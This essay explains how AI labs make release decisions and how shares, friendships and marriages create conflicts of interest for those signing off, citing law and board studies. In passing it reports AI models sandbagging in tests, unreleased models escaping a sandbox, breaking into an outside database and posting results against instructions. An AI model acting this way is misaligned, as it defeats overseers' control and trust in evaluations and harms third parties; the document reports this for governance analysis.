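# Conflicts of Interest and Personal Relationships in AI Labs' Decisions to Release Models

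## How an AI lab decides to release a model, and who decides

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large AI models and offers them to customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. Before a lab releases a new model, someone has to judge that it is safe enough, because the most capable models could help people build weapons or break into computer networks. The lab mostly makes that judgement itself, under a policy it wrote. Many of the people involved own shares in the lab, and some are relatives, spouses or old friends of colleagues whose work they assess. These ties can be conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a reason to ask who made a decision and on what evidence, though it does not prove that the decision was bad.

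Release means making a model available outside the lab, whether to everyone or only to selected customers. Labs often call this "deployment" in their documents. The lab makes the decision under its safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the lab tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds.

A few corporate terms help explain who holds power over a release. Equity is part ownership of a company, usually held as shares, and it rises and falls in value with the company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. Nonprofit control means that a nonprofit, which has no owners, can appoint a company's directors, as the OpenAI Foundation can at OpenAI. A board committee is a group of directors to whom the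 full board assigns a particular task, such as overseeing safety.

### From a trained model to a public release

Once researchers have trained a model, the lab must decide whether its framework applies to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as AI agents that substantially extend the frontier, even if only staff will use them. It also covers major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel of leaders from across OpenAI, decides whether the framework applies.

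Evaluation staff then test the model's capabilities, starting with automated tests. They decide in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI has two such levels. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat. In biology, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives a person with only basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 offered. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to see what a determined attacker might extract. If the scores leave doubt, the SAG can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, attacks on the system by human experts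 (red-teaming) or work by outside evaluators.

Meanwhile, engineers and security staff build the safeguards. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add monitoring that detects and blocks misuse, or restrict access to vetted customers. Red-teamers then try to get past these safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development.

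Staff then write up the risk. At OpenAI, they write a Capabilities Report on the test results and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence that each defence works, and the remaining risk. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8, subject-matter experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company explains whether it believes that the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes such a report every three to six months rather than with each new model, though a significantly more capable release requires its own analysis. On launch day, the public usually sees a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

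The written assessment goes to whoever makes the recommendation. OpenAI's SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group therefore provides expertise from within the company's chain of command and is not an outside check.

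At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates approves releases. That person can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, so both bodies usually learn of the decision after it is made.

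A lab need not release a model to everyone at once. OpenAI lists gradual expansion to wider groups of users as a possible safeguard, because staff can watch for abuse at each stage. A lab may also ask outsiders to evaluate a model before launch. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and independent safety organisations do this for the hacking abilities of Astra, its most capable model of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After public release, the lab keeps looking for misuse and can tighten its safeguards, but customers already have access to the model by then.

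### Who recommends, who decides and who can stop a release

The formal roles differ from lab to lab.

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or the CEO's designee | CEO or designee; the board, which may reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, through the Risk Report | CEO and RSO | CEO and RSO; board and LTBT where their approval is necessary |
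| Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Launch Review forum | Launch Review forum, by withholding approval |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A lab marked "unconfirmed" may still have published the answer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework among the twelve published policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

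The OpenAI row is based on a document from April 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document. The division of roles seems to have stayed the same so far. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, 2026, still describes review with the SAG and oversight by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

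Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a stronger role when a decision to go ahead with a risky model relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that the model adds little danger because rival models already pose much the same danger. In that case, both must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Google's arrangement is less clear. In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that the applications Google builds on those models are reviewed separately. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the lab's safety framework requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) before broad deployment. The April revision of Google DeepMind's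 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section "thin" and says the lab still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. A forum can spread responsibility more widely than a single chief executive can, but outsiders cannot tell whether its members have ties to the teams whose models they approve unless they know who the members are.

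### Internal deployment, limited access and public release

A lab decides more than once who may use a model. OpenAI now distinguishes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model in closed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which people and organisations outside the company use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. External deployment can mean limited access for a few chosen customers or testers, or public release.

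Two incidents at OpenAI in July 2026 suggest that internal deployment can be dangerous even though no customer uses the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that models without their usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Another unreleased model got onto the internet and posted its test results publicly, against instructions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who never boarded it. Internal models also pose a slower risk, because labs use them to write the code for the next generation, and a flawed model could distort the research without anyone noticing.

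Rules are beginning to cover internal use, but they do not always require a public explanation in advance. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models did, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from the automation of research. In its next regular Risk Report, it also reviews how it made such internal decisions and whether they still look reasonable. Outsiders may therefore read the reasoning only after staff have begun to use the model.

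The person deciding can have a conflict of interest in any of these decisions, though the interest may differ from one to another. Public release brings in revenue and can raise the value of the decider's shares. When access is limited, the person who chooses the customers may have invested in one of them or be close to the person who runs it. Internal deployment speeds up the lab's own research, so the people who approve it may want to use the model themselves or be friends with those who do. A safeguard that applies only on launch day would not cover internal deployment.

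### Why the sign-off is a judgement and not a measurement

Tests cannot show how dangerous a model is, which leaves room for a conflict of interest to affect the decision to release it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better tools and techniques for drawing them out. High scores can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, explains that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. A model might also underperform on purpose during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

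The thresholds also need interpretation. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to find that a model has crossed one, and it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk but gives no number. The amount of harm that counts also differs between documents. The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths. At Anthropic, one way for a model to cross the threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation, and nobody can assess that without estimating how fast progress would otherwise have been.

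Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this difficulty in a note of February 10, 2026, on an earlier version of that threshold. The company said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It supplemented those assessments with a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But the finding was still a judgment by people at the company, based on evidence they considered less than conclusive.

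OpenAI faced similar uncertainty about Astra but leaned the other way. One way a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, though OpenAI put no figure on "many". On August 7, 2026, after preliminary evaluations, the company concluded that it could not rule out this level but stressed that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical. The distinction mattered because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but no halt.

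OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements; some training and evaluation met them. On September 1, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* that after more testing "we now believe" the model met the Critical threshold. It announced stronger safeguards for release at the same time. OpenAI may have been right at each point, and its August reading was the cautious one. But its leaders had to decide when the evidence was good enough, and whether the new safeguards met a standard that the 2025 framework had left the company to write.

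Delay is expensive, so a lab cannot simply wait until the doubt is gone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would require the documentation during training rather than at launch.

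Anthropic argues that delay can also make the world less safe, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. The argument may well be sound, but any lab that wants to release a model can make it, and its strength depends on guesses about competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both put limits on its use. Anthropic requires the extra approvals described above. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's model only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

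A delayed release and an unsafe one hurt different people. A delay usually postpones revenue, and everyone with equity in the lab shares that loss, including the executives who approve the release. An unsafe release could harm a great many people who own no shares and have no say in the decision.

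## What a conflict of interest is, and which personal ties count

Most people would agree that an executive who owns shares in a lab has a conflict of interest when deciding on its releases. Cases involving friends and relatives are harder to classify, so an exact definition helps.

In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or, for an AI lab, a sound judgement of whether a release is acceptably safe. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family and colleagues. Most of these are legitimate and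 become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

The philosopher Michael Davis emphasises reliability. On his account, a person has a conflict of interest if someone else relies on them to exercise judgement on the other's behalf, and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. In his commentary on *Taking a Position of Influence*, Davis discusses a university engineer who is asked to join a committee that awards research grants while applying for one of them. The engineer might judge rival proposals too harshly, or might "bend over backward" to be fair and judge them too kindly. Either way, the committee gets a less reliable judgement than it would from someone who hadn't applied, and even the engineer can't tell whether that judgement is too harsh or too kind.

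Philosophers still argue about how wide the definition should be. *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) builds on Davis's work but defines conflicts in the broadest terms, as threats to good judgement. A broad definition covers more of the pressures that matter, but one that covers nearly everything doesn't help anyone decide who should step aside.

Friendship and family ties count under any of these definitions. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on money because officials can measure it and regulate it fairly. Thompson says explicitly that money is no more corrupting than other interests.

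### Why a good decision does not remove the conflict

A judge who hears her brother's case has a conflict of interest even if her verdict is correct. The conflict comes from her being both his sister and his judge, and it exists before she decides anything.

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, rejects a reply often made by people accused of a conflict, that others should look at their decisions and reputation instead. It argues that outsiders usually cannot work out someone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Many of the people affected cannot judge the decision on its merits either, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. This applies strongly to AI releases, because when a model causes no disaster, the reviewers may have been right about the risk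 or just lucky.

Davis and Johnston (2009) argue in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* that the main moral wrong is betraying people who were justified in relying on the professional. If those people know about the conflict and accept it, nobody has deceived them, but the professional's judgement is still less reliable.

### Bias, corruption, appearances and shared incentives

Bias is an actual distortion of judgment. A reviewer can be biased without a conflict of interest, for example if she has too much faith in a test she designed. A reviewer with a conflict may also be unbiased. Corruption goes further than bias, because it involves letting the wrong interest determine a decision. When a gift or stock options have actually distorted a decision, Thompson treats this as a different kind of offence, which may amount to negligence, abuse of power or bribery.

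Thompson and Davis disagree about apparent conflicts of interest. Thompson objects to rules against "even the appearance" of a conflict. Outsiders can never see motives, so in his view every conflict is partly a matter of how things look, and calling one "merely apparent" makes it sound harmless. Davis thinks a conflict is merely apparent if more information would show that it doesn't exist. For example, a safety reviewer has only an apparent conflict if the public knows that she bought shares in her lab but not that she has since sold them all. Davis's distinction seems useful, as long as nobody calls a conflict "apparent" when the reviewer still owns the shares and insists that they don't affect her.

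Duties can also conflict with each other. A new model might help doctors find treatments and also help criminals hack into hospitals, and a lab has good reasons to care about both. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation, because either concern could plausibly come first. Struggling with that choice is a proper part of an executive's job.

An organisational incentive, such as pressure to raise revenue before a rival does, affects whoever holds the post, so it would remain if the lab replaced its chief executive. A personal tie depends on who the person is, so a lab could remove it by replacing a reviewer who is married to the head of product. Equity is both an organisational incentive and a personal interest. A lab that pays everyone partly in shares creates pressure across the whole company, but each employee also has a personal stake, and a founder's may be thousands of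 times larger than a new engineer's. An interest still counts when everyone shares it, though the lab will struggle to find an employee without one.

### The argument that a release decision is conflicted

The argument that a release decision involves a conflict of interest has four premises, each open to challenge: others trust the decider to judge safety for them, the decider has a secondary interest, that interest favours one answer, and the evidence is uncertain enough for that interest to affect the decision.

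**Others trust the decider to judge safety for them.** Professionals can owe duties to people who never hired them, so a lab's chief executive can owe duties to the public while working for the company and its shareholders. American engineers must put public safety first under their professional code, and Davis and Johnston report that engineers usually take "the public" to include everyone who lacks the knowledge, power or opportunity to protect themselves fully from engineers' work. Most people are in that position with frontier models. The labs also invite the public to rely on them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI built public aims into their corporate structures, and the labs' safety frameworks assign the safety judgement to named roles. Executives' duties to shareholders may create a conflict of obligation, but their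 own shares and friendships are not duties.

**The decider has a secondary interest.** A lab leader's shares, career and personal ties are secondary interests, and they create a conflict even if the leader is sincerely committed to the mission. Many people who run AI labs say that they are there to make AI go well for humanity. Some of them could earn plenty elsewhere, and an AI catastrophe would harm them too, but none of this removes the conflict. A doctor who has devoted her life to curing cancer has a conflict of interest in the trial of a cancer drug if she owns the patent. Commitment may even make the conflict harder to notice, because a leader who believes that the world is safer with their lab in front can see almost any launch as a service to the mission. That belief is a possible source of bias, but it is not itself a conflict of interest, since everyone who knows enough to judge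 a model has opinions about AI.

**The interest favours one answer.** Owning equity usually gives people a reason to favour release. Revenue from a launch arrives soon and is fairly predictable, while a catastrophe is uncertain and may come after an executive has sold some shares. Shareholders can also lose no more than their investment, however much damage other people suffer. They do have a reason to want safety, because an unsafe release could ruin the lab. That probably works well for failures that people would quickly trace to the lab, but less well for rare disasters. Personal ties are less predictable. A reviewer may want to help a friend who needs the launch, or to support one who has argued against it. Research on the psychology of such ties, including *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), suggests that affiliation with an interested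 party easily sways judgement.

**A secondary interest can affect a decision more when the evidence is open to judgement.** Labs write down their criteria and involve several people in a decision, which makes it harder for any one person to favour the answer they prefer. Thompson accepts that a conflict matters less for a laboratory technician following a set method than for the scientist in charge. If a model scores far below every danger threshold, a reviewer's marriage or shareholding probably makes no difference. But OpenAI's thresholds rely on holistic judgement, and Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its assessments became more subjective than it wanted. A secondary interest can have the most effect in close cases like these. Review by colleagues helps only if they don't have the same conflict, as they would if they owned the same shares.

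If all four premises hold, the decision is conflicted, and outsiders have a reason to want a second opinion from someone without the interest.

### How the law treats relatives and friends

Company law specifies which personal ties matter, mostly because investors want some directors who can challenge management. The stock exchange Nasdaq requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Its definition of a family member covers a person's spouse, parents, children, siblings and close in-laws, and anyone else who shares the person's home, except domestic employees.

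Under Nasdaq's rules, an independent director cannot be an executive or employee of the company, or have a family member who has been an executive officer there in the past three years. A director is also disqualified if they or a family member received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve-month period within the past three years, with exceptions that include fees for board service and a relative's pay for a non-executive job. Friendship does not automatically disqualify a director, but the board must decide whether a friendship or any other relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgement.

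Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have looked at friendship more closely. It usually becomes an issue in a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, often against the company's leaders. The shareholder must normally first ask the board to bring the case. A court excuses this step if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially.

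In 2002, a shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company tried to sue Stewart over her sale of shares in another company, ImClone. The media company had six directors, and the lower court found that Stewart and one other could not be impartial, so the shareholder needed to show this for only one more. She pointed to a director who had attended the same wedding reception as Stewart and had featured in a magazine article about their friendship. In *Beam v. Stewart*, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, even though Stewart controlled 94% of the votes (Veasey, 2004). Some friendships are as close as family ties or closer, but to show that this was one of them, the shareholder had to give specific facts suggesting that the director would sooner risk her own reputation than the relationship.

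The outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. A year before *Beam*, in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), the software company Oracle asked a court to end a lawsuit that accused some of its directors of insider trading. Oracle had formed a special committee of two directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford, and Oracle and its leaders had given the university financial support. Because the committee wanted to end the case, it had to prove its own independence, and Vice Chancellor Leo Strine found that it had not. CCBJ's *Director Independence Standards* recounts that he did not question the two professors' good faith.

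The Delaware Supreme Court later became more willing to infer a lack of independence from a close friendship. In a 2015 case about the Sanchez family's oil and gas businesses, it considered a director's business ties to the company's chairman and their friendship of five decades. The court contrasted "deeper human friendships" of this kind with the thin social ties in *Beam*, according to Troutman's *Boards Should Be Mindful of Relationships in Assessing Director Independence*. The court also said judges should weigh a director's personal and business ties together.

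In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a shareholder of the games company Zynga sued over shares that its founder, Mark Pincus, and other insiders had sold before the price fell. One director and her husband owned a private plane with Pincus. The court reasoned that people rarely own a plane together unless they are very close friends, and it doubted that she could decide impartially whether to sue him. It also doubted the independence of two directors whom Zynga's own board had not classed as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The shareholder could therefore go ahead with the suit without first asking the board.

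*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the closest of these cases to an AI release, because it began with a safety failure. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died, and a shareholder sued the company's leaders for failing to oversee food safety. One director had started as an assistant to the previous chief executive and risen to a senior post, and the family that ran the company had helped to get a college building named after him. He had once voted against the current chief executive, the previous one's son, on a question of board governance. The court still doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, since a lawsuit is far more serious than a governance vote. It also let the claim that the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety proceed.

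Cleary Gottlieb's *The Delaware Courts’ Evolving View of Director Independence* describes closer scrutiny of directors' relationships, but it also discusses a case against Mark Zuckerberg in which the shareholder failed to cast enough doubt on the directors. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made some challenges to directors' independence harder. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standards, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which the director is not a party. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026). The case concerned the legislature's constitutional power to pass them, so it did not settle how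 close a friendship must be to overcome the presumption.

All of these tests were designed for disputes between shareholders and the people who run their companies, not to assess whether someone can judge the safety of an AI model for the public. For example, Nasdaq does not treat stock ownership by itself as a bar to a director's independence, because a director with shares has a reason to protect other shareholders. In a safety decision, however, those shares are a secondary interest. The rules also focus on directors, but executives usually approve releases, and no executive would pass Nasdaq's test.

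The cases are still useful for the questions the judges asked: how long the friendship has lasted, whether one person owes their career or wealth to the other, and what the decider would lose by saying no. It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to prove its independence, whereas the court presumed that Stewart's directors were independent. A lab that asks the public to accept its own verdict on a model is arguably closer to Oracle's committee.

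### Four invented cases

Conflicts come in degrees. Thompson measures the likelihood of undue influence by the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. He measures the seriousness by the value of what is at stake, how far the consequences would spread, and whether someone independent can review the decision. The cases of the four invented people below show how these factors combine.

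A safety officer who co-founded the lab, owns a large stake in it and has worked beside the chief executive for years has a severe conflict of interest, because she must sometimes rule against a company that she built. This is true even if she cares about safety more than anyone else there. She may also be the person best able to refuse the chief executive, since a newly hired officer could be easier to ignore. Thompson discusses a similar problem in medicine, where the inventor of a treatment may know things that a trial's designers need. The co-founder's knowledge is likewise a good reason to consult her, though it does little to justify giving her the final say.

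**An outside director who is the chief executive's old friend**, with no job at the lab and no shares in it, could pass Nasdaq's specific tests. A Delaware court would want to know much more about the relationship than that the two men are friends. If they met at conferences and have had dinner a few times, the conflict is slight. If they have holidayed together for thirty years, or the director owes his career to the chief executive, he should not decide whether to block a launch that his friend badly wants. This holds even if he intends to be fair, because nobody outside the friendship can check that.

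**A reviewer married to an executive.** This is the easiest of the four cases. The couple probably share the gains from the executive's equity, and a decision to delay could damage the executive's career as well as their wealth. If the reviewer were a director, Nasdaq's rules would not let the company class her as independent. Law firms routinely include marriage in their conflict checks. Davis and Johnston note that a lawyer who marries will immediately tell the firm about the spouse's investments, employer and family connections. The conflict is most severe if the executive runs the product awaiting approval, but an executive who runs an unrelated department still has shares that may rise with the launch.

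A reviewer whose friends all work on the safety team might side with them when they ask for a delay. He might also be reluctant to tell them that the safeguards they spent months building are inadequate, which would favour release. On Davis's account the direction does not matter, because the friendships make his judgement less reliable either way. But people who work together usually become friendly, and if ordinary friendliness counted as a disqualifying conflict, hardly anyone with the right expertise would be left. It makes more sense to ask whose work he is judging. He can reasonably review a model his friends helped test, but someone else should decide whether his closest friend's safeguard is good enough.

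## How a personal tie can change a release judgement

A reviewer assessing his closest friend's safeguard may misjudge it without meaning to do anyone a favour. The friendship can affect how he reads the test results and how much he dreads recommending a delay. It may even be why he was chosen as reviewer, if his friend had a say in the appointment.

None of the studies in this section is about an AI release. Most of the evidence comes from company boards and from experiments in which people acted out or imagined a business decision. It shows that ties can sway people when the right answer is unclear, but how strongly they do so inside an AI lab is unknown.

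### Reading unclear results favourably

Suppose a lab tests whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the model gives good advice on some steps but makes serious mistakes on others. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the model is not yet dangerous, or suspect that the testers didn't try hard enough to get the right answers out of it. If the reviewer's wife is in charge of the launch, he can choose the first conclusion because it is convenient and sincerely believe that he has followed the evidence. Labs do face ambiguous results. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

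Moore and colleagues tested whether people can set a loyalty aside when someone asks for their honest opinion. They put 112 people into groups of four to act out the sale of a fictional company, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. Everyone read the same information about the company. After advising their own side, the agents privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued it at $14 million, and any agent who came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

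The sellers' agents gave an average valuation of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. How the experimenters paid them made no significant difference to these private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, favoured their own side. The agents also underestimated their bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The same researchers found a smaller bias among professional auditors. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

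This experiment tested the effect of taking a side, which an agent can do without liking the person on it. Moore and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment, with another 112 people, that varied how well the agents knew the buyer or seller they advised. Some agents never met that person, some sat next to them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about things like their home towns and hobbies. The researchers expected closer relationships to produce more bias. The agents again leaned towards their own side, but closeness had no significant effect.

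A few minutes of chat is a poor substitute for a marriage or a long friendship, and with only 56 agents across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the results are much better evidence that working for someone biases people's private judgement than that liking them does.

### Sparing friends a loss

A chief executive can read the evidence correctly and still find it hard to order a delay. Suppose a safeguard needs another two months of work. Her co-founder's team has worked through weekends to meet the deadline, and many of the staff hope to sell shares soon after the launch. She would have to give them the news herself and then see them every day. The people an early release might harm are strangers to her, and nobody will know which of them a delay protected.

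In *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014) gave 56 experienced corporate directors a comparable choice. According to Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial*, the directors imagined that they sat on the board of a biotech company whose earnings were likely to fall about $5 million short of the $805 million analysts had forecast. The chief executive would receive a bonus only if earnings reached $810 million, and only the $40 million research budget offered substantial savings. Every $1 million cut from it would add one percentage point to the chance that the company would lose ground to its competitors.

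About a third of the directors read that the chief executive was not a friend. The rest read that the chief executive was a friend, and half of that group also read that they had disclosed the friendship to the board, management and shareholders.

| What the directors imagined | Average cut to research | Share who cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship | $3.53 million | 6% |
| Friendship, not disclosed | $5.83 million | 28% |
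| Friendship, disclosed | $9.71 million | 62% |

A cut of about $10 million was enough to trigger the bonus. The directors would get none of that money, but those whose friend stood to benefit were more willing to risk the company's future for it. The choice resembles releasing a model early, which brings a quick gain to people the decision-maker knows and a possible later loss to people she doesn't know.

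Disclosing the friendship made matters worse. The Conference Board's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014) reports the researchers' explanation that directors who had disclosed it felt they had a moral licence to reward their friend. In a second experiment, with MBA students, Rose and colleagues found that shareholders, who might otherwise have objected to the cuts, were more likely to agree with them if they knew about the friendship.

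Each group had fewer than 20 directors, so the 6% who made a large cut in the group without a friendship were probably one person. The friendships were also imaginary, and directors might treat real friends better or worse.

In a later experiment, reported in *Director Friendships With The CEO*, Norman and Rose (2020) studied directors of non-profit organisations. Those who had never sat on a company board were less willing to manipulate earnings for a friend than for a chief executive who was not a friend, and disclosure did not make them more willing. This was the opposite of the pattern among corporate directors in the original study. But non-profit directors who had also sat on company boards behaved like those corporate directors. The effect of a friendship may therefore depend on what people have learned to expect of a director. A lab with a non-profit parent can't count on its overseers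 to resist a friend in the same way if it recruits them from company boards.

### Taking a colleague's word

Suppose the head of security tells the chief executive that a new monitoring system will catch anyone who tries to use the model for hacking. They have worked together for fifteen years and he has rarely been wrong, so she approves the release without asking to see the attacks that got past the system in testing. Trust like this saves time, and no executive could check everything. But the head of security may honestly overrate his team's work, and her trust in him makes her less likely to find out.

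Cooley's *CEO/Board Relationships* describes a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against three outside directors of a company that had published misleading accounts. Correcting the accounts later wiped out all of the company's profits for 2003 and 2004. The SEC alleged that the directors had wilfully overlooked warning signs and that they "lacked impartiality" because they were longtime friends and neighbours of the chief executive. The company settled, but the directors had not when Cooley wrote, so the claims against them were still allegations. An honest failure to check a friend's claims is harder to spot than the deliberate neglect alleged here, because it usually leaves no record.

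### Choosing reviewers from one's own circle

A leader who chooses a sympathetic reviewer may never have to pressure anyone. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group. Leaders who want people they can trust will think of former colleagues. These may be excellent reviewers, but they are likely to share the leader's view of how much risk is acceptable, and they may feel they owe the leader their position.

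In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) examined how many Fortune 100 boards from 1996 to 2005 would still count as independent if directors' social ties to the chief executive were considered. They treated a shared university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry as a sign of a social tie. By the usual financial and family criteria, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. The figure fell to 62% when directors also had to be free of social ties.

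In 2000, ten of the thirteen directors of the healthcare company Cardinal Health were independent in the conventional sense, but five of those ten had social ties to the chief executive. One of those five came from the chief executive's home town, had graduated from the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job at his own firm.

Conventional independence made no significant difference to a chief executive's pay. When a board was also socially independent, the chief executive earned an average of $3.3 million a year less, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Chief executives whose boards were only conventionally independent were also less likely to lose their jobs or pay when the company did badly. Directors with social ties became more common the longer a chief executive served, which suggests that chief executives bring in people from their own circles.

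These are correlations, and two people who studied the same subject may never have met. The higher pay may also have a more innocent explanation. Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2009), in *The Price of a CEO’s Rolodex*, found that chief executives earn about $17,000 more on average for each additional connection to an executive or director outside the firm. This extra pay was unrelated to several measures of how well the company was governed, so they argue that companies are paying for useful contacts. Hwang and Kim's results count partly against this explanation, because the extra pay in their study was followed by worse performance, which would be surprising if the company were getting something valuable for it.

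Knowledge at Wharton reports that David Larcker and colleagues also linked directors' connections to higher pay, in a much larger sample of 22,074 directors at 3,114 companies. Earlier studies, however, had found little sign that chief executives earn more when directors sit on one another's boards.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, came closer to showing that ties cause harm. They followed 2,083 large American companies between 2000 and 2007 and examined what happened when a director died or retired, because such departures usually have little to do with the company's performance. The company's value rose after a director with ties to the chief executive left, and significantly more than after a director without ties left. Companies with powerful chief executives were also more likely to appoint connected directors. The harm occurred mainly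 in companies where shareholders had weak rights, so other checks may partly make up for a friendly board.

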